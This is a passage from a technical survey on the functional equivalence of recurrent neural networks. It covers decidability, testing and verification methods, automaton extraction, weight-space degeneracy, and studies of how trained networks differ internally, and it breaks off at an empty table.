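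Limiting the length of the strings makes the problem decidable, but it can still be hard. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that deciding whether two networks agree on all strings of up to m tokens is EXP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. This holds even when the alphabet has only one token, so that there is only one string of each length. The difficulty comes from writing m in binary. Twenty binary digits can specify a length of a million, so the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the problem's description.

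They also consider consistent networks, whose probabilities over all finite strings add up to 1. Given such a network and a consistent automaton, an algorithm can decide whether they assign any string probabilities that differ by more than a tolerance c. It compares the two probabilities string by string until the strings checked account for at least 1 − c of the total probability under both systems. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most c under both, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than c. This works with any computable activation function, including tanh. But Chen and colleagues prove that consistency is undecidable for rectified linear networks, so we need some other reason to believe that a network is consistent.

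When input length is limited, the tolerance problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve many problems for which no fast algorithm is known. The proof covers gated networks and networks with only two bits per weight and hidden unit. The network in the proof gives the same predictions at every step, so the difficulty comes entirely from the automaton.

### What undecidability does not imply

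Undecidability means that no single algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of networks, but we can still settle particular pairs. For example, a proof of a few lines shows that rescaling a rectified linear unit as described earlier always produces an equivalent network. If two networks differ, trying all strings in order of length eventually finds a string on which they do, but if they are equivalent, the search runs forever.

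The proof also requires hidden states with unlimited precision. With 16 bits, a base-4 fraction can store only eight digits. A network with fixed precision is a finite automaton, so equivalence is decidable in principle when any token can follow any other. But 128 units of 16 bits allow 2²⁰⁴⁸ states, or about 3 × 10⁶¹⁶. For two such networks, the length bound is 2²⁰⁴⁹ − 2, and the merging algorithm could never finish if a large share of these states were reachable.

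Two networks that are equivalent as mathematical functions may still give slightly different outputs when run, because of rounding. For example, reordering the units changes the order in which a computer adds their contributions, which can change the last digits of the result.

Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether their undecidability result extends to tanh networks that read tokens.

### Exhaustive checking

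The simplest practical test is to run both networks on every sequence of a chosen length and compare their outputs. If the networks produce an output at each step, this also covers all shorter sequences. There are about a million binary sequences of length 20, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 1.25 × 10¹⁴ sequences of length three.

Checking every input up to a chosen length proves that two networks agree on those inputs, but they can still differ on longer ones. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained networks to do arithmetic on an unlimited grid, reading and writing symbols one cell at a time. The networks learned from the visible actions of an expert program. They then built faulty controllers that match the expert on every binary addition of numbers with up to three digits, or every multiplication of numbers with up to five, but stop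 too early on some longer problems. The faulty addition controller has 14 states, and the expert has 11.

The length bound for finite automata assumes that any symbol can follow any other. On the grid, what a controller reads depends on what it wrote earlier, so the bound does not apply. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute a sufficient input length for every pair of such controllers.

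### Verifying the unrolled network

It is impossible to check every input sequence when the inputs are real-valued. However, a recurrent network that runs for L steps is equivalent to a feed-forward network with one copy of the update for each step. For rectified linear networks, one can then write the claim that two networks agree as a formula of linear equations and inequalities, with two cases for each unit depending on whether its input is positive.

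Unrolling two recurrent networks for L steps turns them into feed-forward networks. Bollig proves that it is decidable whether two feed-forward networks of rectified linear units agree on every input in a stated range. For the recurrent networks, a positive answer covers only sequences up to length L. The problem is coNP-complete, so the known methods can take exponential time. Two ten-unit networks unrolled for 20 steps contain 400 rectified linear units, which gives up to 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, although solvers can often rule out many combinations together. Bollig also shows that for formulas that allow logistic, tanh and logarithmic units as well, decidability is equivalent to an open problem Tarski posed about arithmetic with the exponential function.

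Replacing exact values with intervals reduces the computation needed. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to calculate the range of each hidden unit at one step from the ranges at the previous step. This can prove, for example, that an output stays positive, but it works poorly for comparing networks. If two identical networks both have outputs between 0 and 1, subtracting the intervals shows only that the difference lies between −1 and 1.

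### Extracting automata

Another approach is to extract an automaton from each network and compare the automata with the merging algorithm. The L* algorithm builds an automaton using two kinds of query. A membership query returns the output on one string, which we can get by running the network. An equivalence query checks whether the current automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a string on which it fails. Marzouk and de la Higuera describe how Weiss and colleagues applied L* to recurrent networks with approximate answers to the equivalence queries. The comparison of the two automata is exact, but each automaton may differ from its network on strings that the approximate queries missed.

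Papazov and colleagues extract automata from the hidden states. They run a trained network on random inputs and link hidden states that are within ε of each other. Each linked group becomes a state of the automaton. If a symbol leads from one group to several others, they merge those groups. When this causes a contradiction, they halve ε and start again. In a second version of the network, each column of the weight matrices is a set of probabilities. They train these probabilities to be close to 0 or 1 and keep only the most likely transitions.

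The extracted automata have more states than the expert programs, but Papazov and colleagues prove that they take the same actions as those programs on every valid input. For binary addition, the proof divides the calculation into 27 phases, such as scanning for the plus sign or carrying a digit. It lists the states the extracted automaton can be in during each phase and shows that, for every symbol that can occur, the expert and the automaton write the same symbol, move the same way and enter the same next phase. By induction, this finite set of checks covers numbers of any length. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and the researchers verified them. The table shows the results of the two extraction methods on three of the five tasks.

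| Task | States in the expert | States in the extracted automata | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 and 17 | 50 and 52 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 and 52 | 130 and 201 |
| Simulating any Turing machine | 15 | 44 and 28 | 160 and 162 |

These proofs apply to the automata. For the first extraction method, they extend to the trained network only if further runs would never change the automaton. In one experiment, the automaton stopped changing after 23 runs, which supports this assumption but does not prove it.

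### Random testing

Random testing requires only the ability to run both networks. If they disagree on a fraction p of the sequences from some distribution, the probability of finding no disagreement in N independent sequences is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.1% and N = 3,000, this is just under 5%. So if 3,000 sequences reveal no disagreement, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, the 95% bound is about 3/N, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million sequences.

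The sequences must be independent. Outputs at different steps of the same sequence are not independent, so 100 sequences of 30 steps do not count as 3,000 tests. The bound applies only to inputs from the distribution that produced the sequences. For example, suppose two networks differ only when the first 20 binary inputs are all 1. If the inputs are random, 3,000 tests will miss the difference 99.7% of the time, but a user who starts with a long row of 1s will find it on the first attempt.

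Papazov and colleagues describe a similar failure in the Neural GPU, an earlier network for arithmetic. It performed well on random binary numbers 100 times longer than those in its training data, but researchers later found errors on problems with long carries, which random numbers rarely produce. Papazov and colleagues therefore test their own networks on numbers that repeat a single digit, as well as on ten random pairs of numbers at each length. Ten random pairs without an error would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 26%.

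## Agreement on a restricted set of inputs

Random testing compares two networks only on inputs from a chosen distribution. Most claims that two trained networks compute the same function have a similar limit, because they refer to a task. A task can restrict the comparison in four ways:

- It uses only some inputs, such as pulses of size −1, 0 and 1.
- Its trials have a limited length.
- It scores the output only at some time steps, such as those after a cue to respond.
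- It tolerates some error.

Restricting the inputs can enlarge the set of equivalent networks but never shrink it, and the same is true of the other three relaxations. Let E(S, ε) be the set of networks whose outputs differ from those of a reference network by at most ε at every pair (u, t) in S. If S′ is a subset of S and ε′ ≥ ε, every network in E(S, ε) is also in E(S′, ε′).

This argument uses the largest difference between outputs. With an average difference, dropping inputs can increase the difference and so exclude networks. For example, suppose two networks differ by 1 on 1% of the sequences and agree on the rest. Their average difference is 0.01, but it becomes 1 if the task includes only that 1%.

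Restricting a tanh network's inputs to −1, 0 and 1 can add a continuum of networks to the set that matches its outputs, as networks P and Q showed, but restricting them to an interval of real numbers adds none.

### Length, scoring and tolerance

Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation*, show how much sequence length can matter. Their target function multiplies the latest input by a constant w and ignores earlier inputs. A linear network with d units matches the target's last output on all sequences of length k exactly when its first Markov parameter is w and the next k − 1 are zero. If k is greater than d, the Cayley-Hamilton argument from the previous section shows that all later parameters are zero too, so the network matches the target at every length.

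A network can match the target on every sequence no longer than its number of units and still fail on longer ones. In one example, the target output is w times the current input, and the network's units form a ring. The input enters unit 1, every unit passes its value to the next at each step, and the output is w times the value of unit 1. With ten units, the network matches the target on every sequence of up to ten inputs. At step 11, the first input arrives back at unit 1, so the output is w times the sum of the first and eleventh inputs. Up to step 10, the hidden state contains every input so far, although the target function needs no memory.

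Training may avoid such networks. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove that if w is positive, k is at least 3, the recurrent matrix A starts out symmetric and the input weights B start out equal to the readout weights C, then gradient descent keeps A symmetric and B equal to C. Any perfect fit it reaches also works at all lengths, because CA²B is then the squared length of AB. A perfect fit makes CA²B zero, so AB is zero, and so are all the later Markov parameters. In their experiments, A usually stayed far from zero, so even the networks that worked at all lengths did not have the simplest weights.

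Without such a bias, the error beyond the training length can be arbitrarily large. *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* (2024) gives a construction with d non-interacting units, each with its own decay factor. If the factors are all different, the readout weights can be chosen to give the first d Markov parameters any values. If d is greater than k, the first k can therefore match the target while the next one is a million. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) attributes trained models' failures on long sequences to hidden states they never reached in training.

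If a task scores only the output at the end of a trial, the earlier outputs don't affect performance. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) points out that such tasks also have solutions in which the hidden state changes sign at every step. For example, a linear one-unit network with input, recurrent and readout weights of 1 outputs 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 when it receives a single input of 1 at the first step. Changing the recurrent weight to −1 makes the outputs 1, −1, 1, −1, 1. The fifth output is the same, so the two networks perform equally well if only that output counts.

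The effect of tolerating error is harder to count, because it depends on the tolerance. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, trained 64-unit tanh networks, each with 4,611 weights and biases, on a flip-flop task in which each of three outputs must hold the last nonzero pulse on its own input channel. They measured how much a change in the weights alters the outputs as half the mean squared difference from the original outputs on a fixed set of trials. Using a quadratic approximation of this measure, they then counted the independent directions in which the weights can move a distance of 1 without raising it above a limit.

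| Limit on the output difference | Directions within the limit (median of five networks) |
|---|---|
| 0.00000054 | 1,701 |
| 0.000054 | 3,684 |
| 0.0054 | 4,418 |

When directions in weight space are ranked by how strongly they affect the outputs, the sensitivity falls smoothly, with no gap between the directions that matter and those that do not. A claim that most of a network's weights are free therefore needs to specify how much the outputs may change.

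Huang, Ostrow and colleagues also compared preserving a network's outputs with preserving only its performance, which is a weaker constraint. They used an image classifier, which is not recurrent, and changed its internal representations by a set amount while preserving either all its outputs on 512 images or only its average loss on them. The classifier kept 99% of its original predictions on those images when its outputs were preserved, and 79% when only its average loss was.

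### Directions that the task never uses

A network may visit only a small part of its state space during a task, and many changes to its recurrent weights then have no effect. Suppose every hidden state the network visits is a weighted sum of the same k vectors, where k is less than the number of units n. These sums form a k-dimensional subspace V. Let Δ be any n-by-n matrix such that Δv = 0 for every v in V. Then (W + Δ)v = Wv, so replacing the recurrent matrix W with W + Δ does not change the states the network visits during the task.

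This change leaves every hidden state and output on the task exactly as before. Both networks start from the same state. If they have the same state hₜ₋₁ at some step, then

(W + Δ)hₜ₋₁ = Whₜ₋₁ + Δhₜ₋₁ = Whₜ₋₁,

because hₜ₋₁ is in V. The recurrent input to every unit is the same, so the next hidden state is too. The argument applies to any activation function and any length of trial, provided that V contains all the states visited.

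Each row of Δ has n entries and must be perpendicular to the k vectors, which leaves n − k free parameters per row and n(n − k) in total. With 64 units and an 8-dimensional subspace, 64 × 56 = 3,584 of the recurrent matrix's 4,096 degrees of freedom remain unconstrained. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* (2020) obtains the same count for a single neuron. If the neuron receives N connections and its responses to P activity patterns are known, N − P dimensions of its weights are unconstrained.

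In a tanh network with fixed input weights and biases, only one recurrent matrix produces a given set of task trajectories. Tanh is one-to-one, so the hidden states determine the total input to every unit. Rectified linear networks are less constrained because a unit whose value is zero could have a total input of zero or any negative number.

Adding Δ, unlike changing the basis, leaves the hidden states on the task unchanged, so recording every unit on every trial would not reveal which of these networks produced the data. Similarly, in control engineering, measurements of a linear system's inputs and hidden states determine the system only if they satisfy a full-rank condition, according to *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023). *Weak and Strong Data Informativity with Structural Priors for System Analysis* (2026) states that, for n state variables and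 m inputs, this condition means the combined vectors of state and input must span all n + m dimensions. Otherwise, infinitely many systems fit the measurements exactly.

The change usually affects the outputs once an input takes the hidden state outside V. Suppose a tanh network has two units, input weights 1 and 2, readout weights of 1 and no recurrent connections. If every input is −1, 0 or 1, its hidden state is always (−0.762, −0.964), (0, 0) or (0.762, 0.964), so V is a line. A matrix with first row (0.964, −0.762) and second row (0, 0) maps every point on this line to zero. Adding this matrix to the recurrent weights gives a network with the same outputs on every sequence of these three inputs.

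When the inputs are 0.5 and then 0, the original network's second output is 0. In the modified network, the first input produces the state (0.462, 0.762), which is not on the line. Unit 1 then receives 0.964 × 0.462 − 0.762 × 0.762 = −0.135, and the second output is −0.134. The modified network therefore retains information about some earlier inputs, which the original does not, but none of those inputs occur in the task.

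Trained networks can also differ on inputs outside their task. Starting from one trained flip-flop network, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues produced three others whose accuracy on the training distribution was also at least 0.99. When they made the input pulses weaker than in training, two of the three lost accuracy before the original did.

The added matrix can be arbitrarily large, but a large one makes the network sensitive to small errors in its hidden state. Suppose we multiply the added row in the example by 10, to about (9.64, −7.62). The outputs on the task are still the same in exact arithmetic. But if noise shifts unit 1 slightly and the next input is 0, the shift grows about 9.6 times larger, whereas in the original network it disappears. Even rounding errors of 10⁻¹⁶ could grow to a visible size in about 16 such steps.

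In practice, hidden states usually lie near a subspace rather than exactly in it. Suppose they stray from V by at most δ, and let eₜ be the distance between the two networks' hidden states at step t. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so

eₜ ≤ ‖W + Δ‖ eₜ₋₁ + ‖Δ‖ δ,

where ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. If ‖W + Δ‖ is 0.9, the distance never exceeds 10‖Δ‖δ. If it is greater than 1, the bound grows with the length of the trial.

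A small test set always leaves some directions in hidden state space unused, however complicated the network is. In five trials of ten steps, each starting from a zero hidden state, the network computes its next state from at most 45 nonzero hidden states. In a 64-unit network, these states leave at least 19 dimensions unused, so the recurrent weights have at least 64 × 19 = 1,216 free parameters.

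Some training methods use these directions to learn new tasks without disturbing old ones. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) describes a rule by Duncker and colleagues that collects the hidden states and inputs from earlier tasks as the columns of a matrix Z. It then multiplies each weight update on the right by

(ZZᵀ/λ + I)⁻¹,

where λ is a positive constant. Directions that the earlier tasks never used pass through this matrix unchanged. If the squared values along a direction add up to 99λ, only 1% of the update in that direction remains. A matching matrix on the left limits which changes the update can make to the units' inputs.

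### Remembering a stimulus for one moment

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, analyze a task that scores the output at a single moment. A linear network receives a brief pulse of size z and must output z after a delay τ. Its hidden state x changes continuously:

dx/dt = −x + Wx + b u(t)

y(t) = cᵀx(t)

The vector b holds the input weights and c the readout weights. The pulse sets the hidden state to zb, and the output at time t is z times

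g(t) = cᵀ e^((−I+W)t) b,

where the matrix exponential carries the hidden state forward by a time t. The network does the task exactly when g(τ) = 1. Equivalence on all inputs would require two networks to have the same g(t) at every t. The function of a linear network with 50 units has 100 degrees of freedom, as explained earlier, and this task fixes only one of them.

One solution holds the stimulus in a persistent mode, a single direction of the hidden state that decays very slowly. Its recurrent matrix is W = αccᵀ, where c is the readout vector and has length 1. The matrix has rank one because it acts on only one direction, and the input weights also point along c. As α approaches 1, the decay stops and the output stays at z.

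Another solution is a chain, in which each unit passes its activity to the next with strength k and loses its own at rate a. The last unit provides the output. The stimulus passes through many modes and reaches the readout around time τ. Qian and Pehlevan also construct an oscillating network, whose modes rotate at different speeds and all align at τ.

The table shows outputs after a pulse of size 1. The chain has 50 units and a = 49/τ, and the pulse enters at the far end. The oscillating network has 51 units.

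| Time after the pulse | Persistent mode, α near 1 | Chain | Oscillating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ/2 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| τ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2τ | 1.000 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
| 3τ | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.368 |

The persistent network and the chain differ during the delay and after it. The oscillating network outputs almost nothing for most of the delay, but its output returns in weaker bursts at 3τ, 5τ and so on. Also scoring the output at τ/2 would distinguish the persistent network from the other two, and scoring it at 3τ would distinguish all three.

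The solutions also differ in two costs, and each is lower on one of them. Qian and Pehlevan define the weight cost as the sum of the squared recurrent and input weights, and the activity cost as the squared length of the hidden state, summed over all time after a pulse of size 1. For delays of at least 1, they prove that no stable network has a weight cost below 2. As α approaches 1, the persistent network's weight cost approaches 2, but its activity cost grows without limit because the hidden state decays more and more slowly. With τ = 10 and α = 0.99, the weight cost is 2.2 and the activity cost is 61.

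The chain keeps its activity low by staying almost silent until the response is due. Qian and Pehlevan prove that the activity cost of an N-unit network is at least τ/N. If a chain has a = N/τ, strong amplification from unit to unit, and a pulse spread optimally over the units, its activity cost is close to πτ/N. For 50 units and a delay of τ = 10, this is 0.63, but the cost of the recurrent weights alone is then more than 2,000.

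Low activity also makes the output more sensitive to noise. Let q(t) describe how strongly a small disturbance of each unit at time t changes the output at time τ. For a pulse of size 1, the product q(t)ᵀx(t) equals g(τ), which is 1, at every moment of the delay. When the hidden state is small, q must therefore be large. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

(activity cost) × (noise cost) ≥ τ²,

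where the noise cost adds up the squared length of q. During a delay of 10, random noise in the units adds at most 10 times its own variance to the output of the persistent network. In a 50-unit chain with a = 5 and k = 10, the factor is on the order of 10²⁷.

These costs can differ even when two networks have the same output at every moment. Before any adjustment, the oscillating network has an activity cost of 27 for a delay of 10. A change of basis that shrinks every direction except the readout can bring that cost close to 0.45 without changing g(t) at any time.

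Tolerating error makes much less difference here than leaving time steps unscored. If the task allows a mean squared error of 0.01 for stimuli with variance 1, g(τ) can be 0.9 instead of 1. For any given recurrent matrix, this lowers the minimum combined penalty on activity and input weights by 19%, but the trade-offs between solutions remain.

Qian and Pehlevan found a similar division in 80-unit tanh networks that had to report a stimulus of −1 or 1 throughout a short scored window after the delay. When training mainly penalized large weights, the networks stored each stimulus at a stable fixed point, a hidden state that stays the same without input. When the penalty on activity was strong enough, the stable fixed points disappeared, and the networks instead passed through a sequence of states that became active around the scored window.

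### Removing connections from trained networks

Dräger removed parts of the recurrent matrix in trained tanh networks to look for changes that preserve the output on a task's inputs. A change from W to W̃ is an ε-stabilizer on a task if the networks before and after it are equivalent on that task within tolerance ε. The input and readout weights must stay fixed, because refitting the readout would instead test whether the hidden state still contains the necessary information.

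Dräger uses the Schur decomposition, W = QTQᵀ, to choose which parts to remove. Q rotates or reflects the coordinate axes so that W becomes T, which has only zeros below its diagonal blocks. Each block is a single number or a two-by-two matrix, and the blocks' eigenvalues are those of W. The entries above the blocks are one-way couplings from later coordinates to earlier ones. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 3) and (0, 0.5) has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, and the 3 is a coupling from the second coordinate to the first. Replacing the 3 with 0 leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but can greatly change how the network responds to an input.

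Dräger sorts the coordinates by the size of their eigenvalues. The leading coordinates are those with eigenvalues at least 90% as large as the largest, and the rest form the remainder. This gives three groups of couplings: within the leading coordinates, within the remainder, and from the remainder to the leading coordinates.

The 72-unit copy network mentioned earlier started training with an orthogonal recurrent matrix. After reading its eight symbols, it repeats them without further input for 128 steps. Each symbol consists of eight signs, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5. Removing the couplings within the remainder left accuracy at 1.00. Removing the couplings from the remainder to the leading coordinates lowered it to 0.639, and removing those within the leading coordinates lowered it to 0.876.

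Another 72-unit network solved the same task under a constraint that kept its one-way couplings close to zero throughout training. Removing any of the three groups left its accuracy at 1.00. The task therefore does not require the couplings from the remainder to the leading coordinates, although one trained network depends on them.

Dräger then trained 64-unit networks on three more tasks: the flip-flop task, generating a sine wave at a given frequency, and adding up whichever of several inputs is relevant over time. The error in the table is the squared error divided by the variance of the correct output, so a network that always gave the average correct output would score 1. The values are averages over three networks per task.

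| Task | Error before removal | Increase without couplings within the remainder | Increase without couplings from the remainder to the leading coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| Sine wave | 0.004 | 2.08 | 1.73 |
| Selective addition | 0.010 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

The couplings that can be removed from the copy network without harm are the most damaging ones to remove in two of the other tasks. Dräger concludes that no group is safe to remove in general, and describes the harmless removals as candidate approximate invariances of particular trained networks. The experiments cover few networks and only simple tasks.

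Dräger also notes that the tasks are low-dimensional, so the networks may use only a small subspace of their hidden states. Removing a coupling could then be harmless because it acts on directions that the hidden states never occupy during the task, as with the matrix Δ above. The experiments do not distinguish this explanation from one based on the Schur coordinates. That would require measuring how much the removed couplings overlap with the directions in which the hidden state varies and with those that the readout uses.

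## How much networks trained on the same task differ inside

The two copy networks that Dräger examined solved the same task but needed different couplings. Several groups have trained hundreds or thousands of networks on the same tasks to find out how common such differences are. Two early studies seem to disagree. Maheswaranathan and Williams found that networks trained on one task have the same arrangement of fixed points, even across architectures. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found qualitatively different dynamics among networks that differed only in size and random initialization.

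### Fixed points and line attractors

A fixed point is a hidden state that stays the same while the input is constant. It is stable if nearby hidden states move toward it and unstable if some move away.

For example, a tanh unit with recurrent weight 2, no bias and zero input has three fixed points, −0.958, 0 and 0.958, which are the solutions of x = tanh(2x). A small displacement from −0.958 or 0.958 shrinks to about 17% of its size at each step, so both points are stable. A small displacement from 0 roughly doubles at each step, so 0 is unstable.

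This unit can remember one bit. If its input weight is 3, an input of −1 moves the hidden state from 0.958 to tanh(1.915 − 3) = −0.795. With no further input, the state then settles at −0.958. Three such units, one per channel, can do the flip-flop task described earlier. Each unit has three fixed points, so the network has 27. Eight are stable and form the corners of a cube. The other 19 are unstable and lie at the cube's center and the midpoints of its edges and faces.

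A line attractor is a continuous line of stable resting points, which can store a real number. A linear unit with recurrent and input weights of 1 has a line attractor, because it adds each input to its state and keeps the sum when the input stops. With a recurrent weight of 0.999, the sum would fade by 0.1% per step. Researchers usually count states that change this slowly as approximate fixed points. Some networks instead settle into a limit cycle, a closed loop of hidden states that they pass through repeatedly.

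Networks that give the same outputs on a restricted set of inputs can have different numbers of fixed points. The two parity networks from the earlier section give the same outputs on every binary sequence. An input of 0 leaves the state of either network unchanged, so every reachable state is a fixed point under that input. The sign network has two reachable fixed points and the circle network has four.

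### The same fixed points in different architectures

Maheswaranathan and Williams trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: flip-flop, generating a sine wave at a given frequency, and context-dependent integration. In the last task, the network receives two noisy inputs and a cue indicating which one to add up over time and which to ignore. The networks covered four architectures, including gated designs such as GRUs and LSTMs, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularization.

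On the flip-flop task, the networks stored each of the eight possible outputs at its own stable fixed point, as in the three-unit example. To compare the arrangements, the researchers started each network 100 times near each of its fixed points and recorded where it went. The transition probabilities were similar across architectures. On the sine-wave task, each target frequency had one fixed point, and the hidden state oscillated around it at roughly that frequency. On context-dependent integration, all the architectures formed approximate line attractors.

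The shapes of the hidden-state trajectories, however, differed systematically between architectures and between activation functions. Near the line attractor, basic networks integrated their input along a single direction with an eigenvalue close to 1, while gated networks used many such directions.

Comparing the flip-flop networks required them all to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded those with an unusual number, less than 10% of the total. This removed some networks whose fixed points were arranged differently, so the reported agreement applies to the large majority of trained networks, not to every one.

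### Different solutions to timing and comparison tasks

Turner and colleagues trained 400 basic tanh networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three other tasks. In interval reproduction, the network receives two pulses and must produce a third after the same interval. In interval discrimination, it reports which of two intervals was longer. In delayed discrimination, it reports which of two pulses was larger.

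The networks reproduced intervals in different ways. In one network, the hidden state followed the same path during both intervals. The first pulse started a countdown from the longest training interval, and the second pulse moved the state back to an earlier point on the path. In another network, the second pulse moved the state to a separate region. Both networks responded correctly for the training intervals of 20 to 50 steps. When the second pulse came too late, the first network responded before the pulse arrived, while the other network's state kept circling on a limit cycle.

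Among networks trained on delayed discrimination, some stored the size of the first pulse at approximate fixed points, and others stored it in limit cycles. The oscillations did not appear in the output during training trials, but they did with larger pulses and longer delays.

Turner and colleagues reduced each network to a graph by merging hidden states with the same output and the same relation to past and future inputs, then sorted the networks into types by their graphs. Four types covered 93% of the networks for interval reproduction and 88% for interval discrimination. The networks for delayed discrimination varied more, with eight types covering 69%.

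Some solutions are isolated from one another in weight space, as a linear network with two units and no input illustrates. Suppose its hidden state starts at (1, 0) and must be (0, 1) two steps later. If the rows of the recurrent matrix are (a, b) and (c, d), the state after two steps is (a² + bc, c(a + d)), so the weights must satisfy

a² + bc = 0 and c(a + d) = 1.

For any a and any nonzero c, setting b = −a²/c and d = 1/c − a gives a solution. The solutions therefore form two continuous surfaces, one with positive c and one with negative c. No path of solutions connects them, because c cannot be zero. The hidden state passes through (0.707, 0.707) when a = c = 0.707 and through (−0.707, −0.707) when a = c = −0.707.

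Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 two-unit tanh networks on a continuous-time version of this task and found larger differences. Some networks had a stable fixed point near the target, some had a limit cycle near it, and others passed through the target and then decayed to zero. The initial weights largely determined which solution a network reached.

The two studies are consistent on the task they share. Turner and colleagues also trained networks on context-dependent integration, and every one formed an approximate line attractor. The networks' errors on unusual inputs varied considerably, but only in degree. Turner and colleagues suggest that solutions vary more when a task requires an informative output only at the end of a trial. The tasks Maheswaranathan and Williams used require informative output throughout the trial.

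### What makes trained networks more or less alike

Huang and colleagues tested how training conditions affect solution degeneracy, the spread among networks that do a task equally well. They trained 3,400 tanh networks in 68 groups of 50. The networks in a group differed only in their random initialization and the randomness of training. The tasks were flip-flop, sine-wave generation, delayed discrimination and path integration, in which the network tracks its position from its direction and speed. Training stopped soon after the error reached a threshold set for each task.

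They compared the networks in each group at three levels:

- For weights, they reordered the units of one network to bring its recurrent matrix as close as possible to the other's, and measured the remaining distance.
- For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that predicts how each network's hidden states change over time, and measured the distance between the rules after the best rotation.
- For behavior, they calculated the standard deviation of the networks' errors on trials longer than those used in training. They doubled the delay in delayed discrimination and the whole trial in the other tasks.

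On average, the dynamics of two different networks were about ten times as far apart as two samples of trajectories from the same network, so sampling noise cannot explain the differences between networks.

The weight distance can be positive even for networks that compute the same function on all inputs, because it accounts for reordering units but not for flipping their signs. The behavioral measure compares errors rather than outputs, so networks could behave differently even if the spread were zero.

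The table shows how each change affected the differences between networks.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| More units | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty for high-rank or non-sparse weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

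Huang and colleagues found that every way they made a task harder made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike. They usually added input and output channels, for example by increasing the flip-flop task from 3 bits to 32. In delayed discrimination, they also lengthened the delay or added a second output for the size of the difference between the pulses.

The effect on dynamics fits the contravariance principle of Cao and Yamins, which holds that harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions. In the flip-flop task, the readout is linear, so the hidden state of an accurate network must contain a linear copy of every output. In a 128-unit network, this constrains 3 dimensions of the hidden state for the 3-bit task and 32 for the 32-bit task. The 32-bit task also requires the network to be able to hold any of about 4.3 billion combinations of outputs, compared with eight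 for the 3-bit task.

The effect on weights probably comes from how far training has to move them. For an easy task, a network can rely largely on the varied responses that its random initial weights produce. For a harder task, it must learn responses suited to the task, which is called feature learning. Huang and colleagues confirmed that the weights changed more on harder tasks. Because the networks start from different weights, and many sets of weights can produce similar dynamics, training that moves the weights further does not necessarily bring them closer together.

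To test this explanation, they kept the task fixed and varied the strength of feature learning by rescaling the outputs and the learning rate. Stronger feature learning again made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike.

Part of the increase in weight distance may reflect larger weights. Multiplying both recurrent matrices by 2 doubles the distance between them, although their relative difference stays the same. The result also does not imply that harder tasks allow more sets of weights, because a task can leave many directions in weight space unconstrained even if training does not move the networks far apart along them.

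Networks with similar dynamics on training trials can still behave differently on longer trials. Feature learning made the dynamics on training trials more alike, but it made the errors on longer trials more variable, and in three of the four tasks the average error also rose. Huang and colleagues suspect that the networks overfitted the training trials.

Huang and colleagues found that larger networks were more alike at all three levels when the weights and learning rate were scaled to keep feature learning roughly constant. They used this scaling because wider networks often rely more on their initial random responses, so size and feature learning would otherwise change together. With ordinary scaling, the widest networks trained on the flip-flop task learned fewer features and their dynamics became less alike.

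The result for weights is harder to interpret than the result for dynamics. To compare networks of different sizes, Huang and colleagues divide the weight distance by n², the number of recurrent weights. But for unrelated random matrices whose entries have the same typical size, the distance grows only in proportion to n. The normalized distance would therefore halve when n doubles, even if larger networks were no more alike.

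Making the sine-wave task harder had the same effects on the dynamics and weights of GRUs, but Huang and colleagues did not test GRUs on the other tasks. In tanh networks trained to predict a chaotic system, all four changes in the table also had the same effects on dynamics and weights.

Networks that perform equally well in these experiments can still produce different outputs. The threshold for the sine-wave task is a mean squared error of 0.05, so the outputs of two networks at that threshold could differ by up to 0.45 in root mean square, on a wave with amplitude 1.

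### Training networks to avoid the usual solution

If independently trained networks reach the same solution, the task may require it or training may favor it. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* by training networks on a task while penalizing similarity to previously trained networks.

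They first trained a reference network in the usual way. They then trained a second network to minimize

task error + 0.05 × S,

where S is the fraction of the variance in the reference network's activity that a linear map can predict from the new network's activity. A third network received a penalty for similarity to both. Before calculating S, they removed the part of each network's activity that affects the readout, because accurate networks have to share it.

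The direction of prediction matters because a new network could reproduce the reference network's solution in a few dimensions and have irrelevant activity in the others. If S measured how well the reference network predicts the new one, that activity would lower S without changing how the new network does the task.

Qian and Pehlevan applied the method to context-dependent integration, the flip-flop task and a task that requires remembering an angle during a delay. For comparison, they trained 40 standard networks per task, using ten random initializations at each of four initial weight scales. All the networks had 128 tanh units.

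| Task | Standard networks | Networks with the similarity penalty |
|---|---|---|
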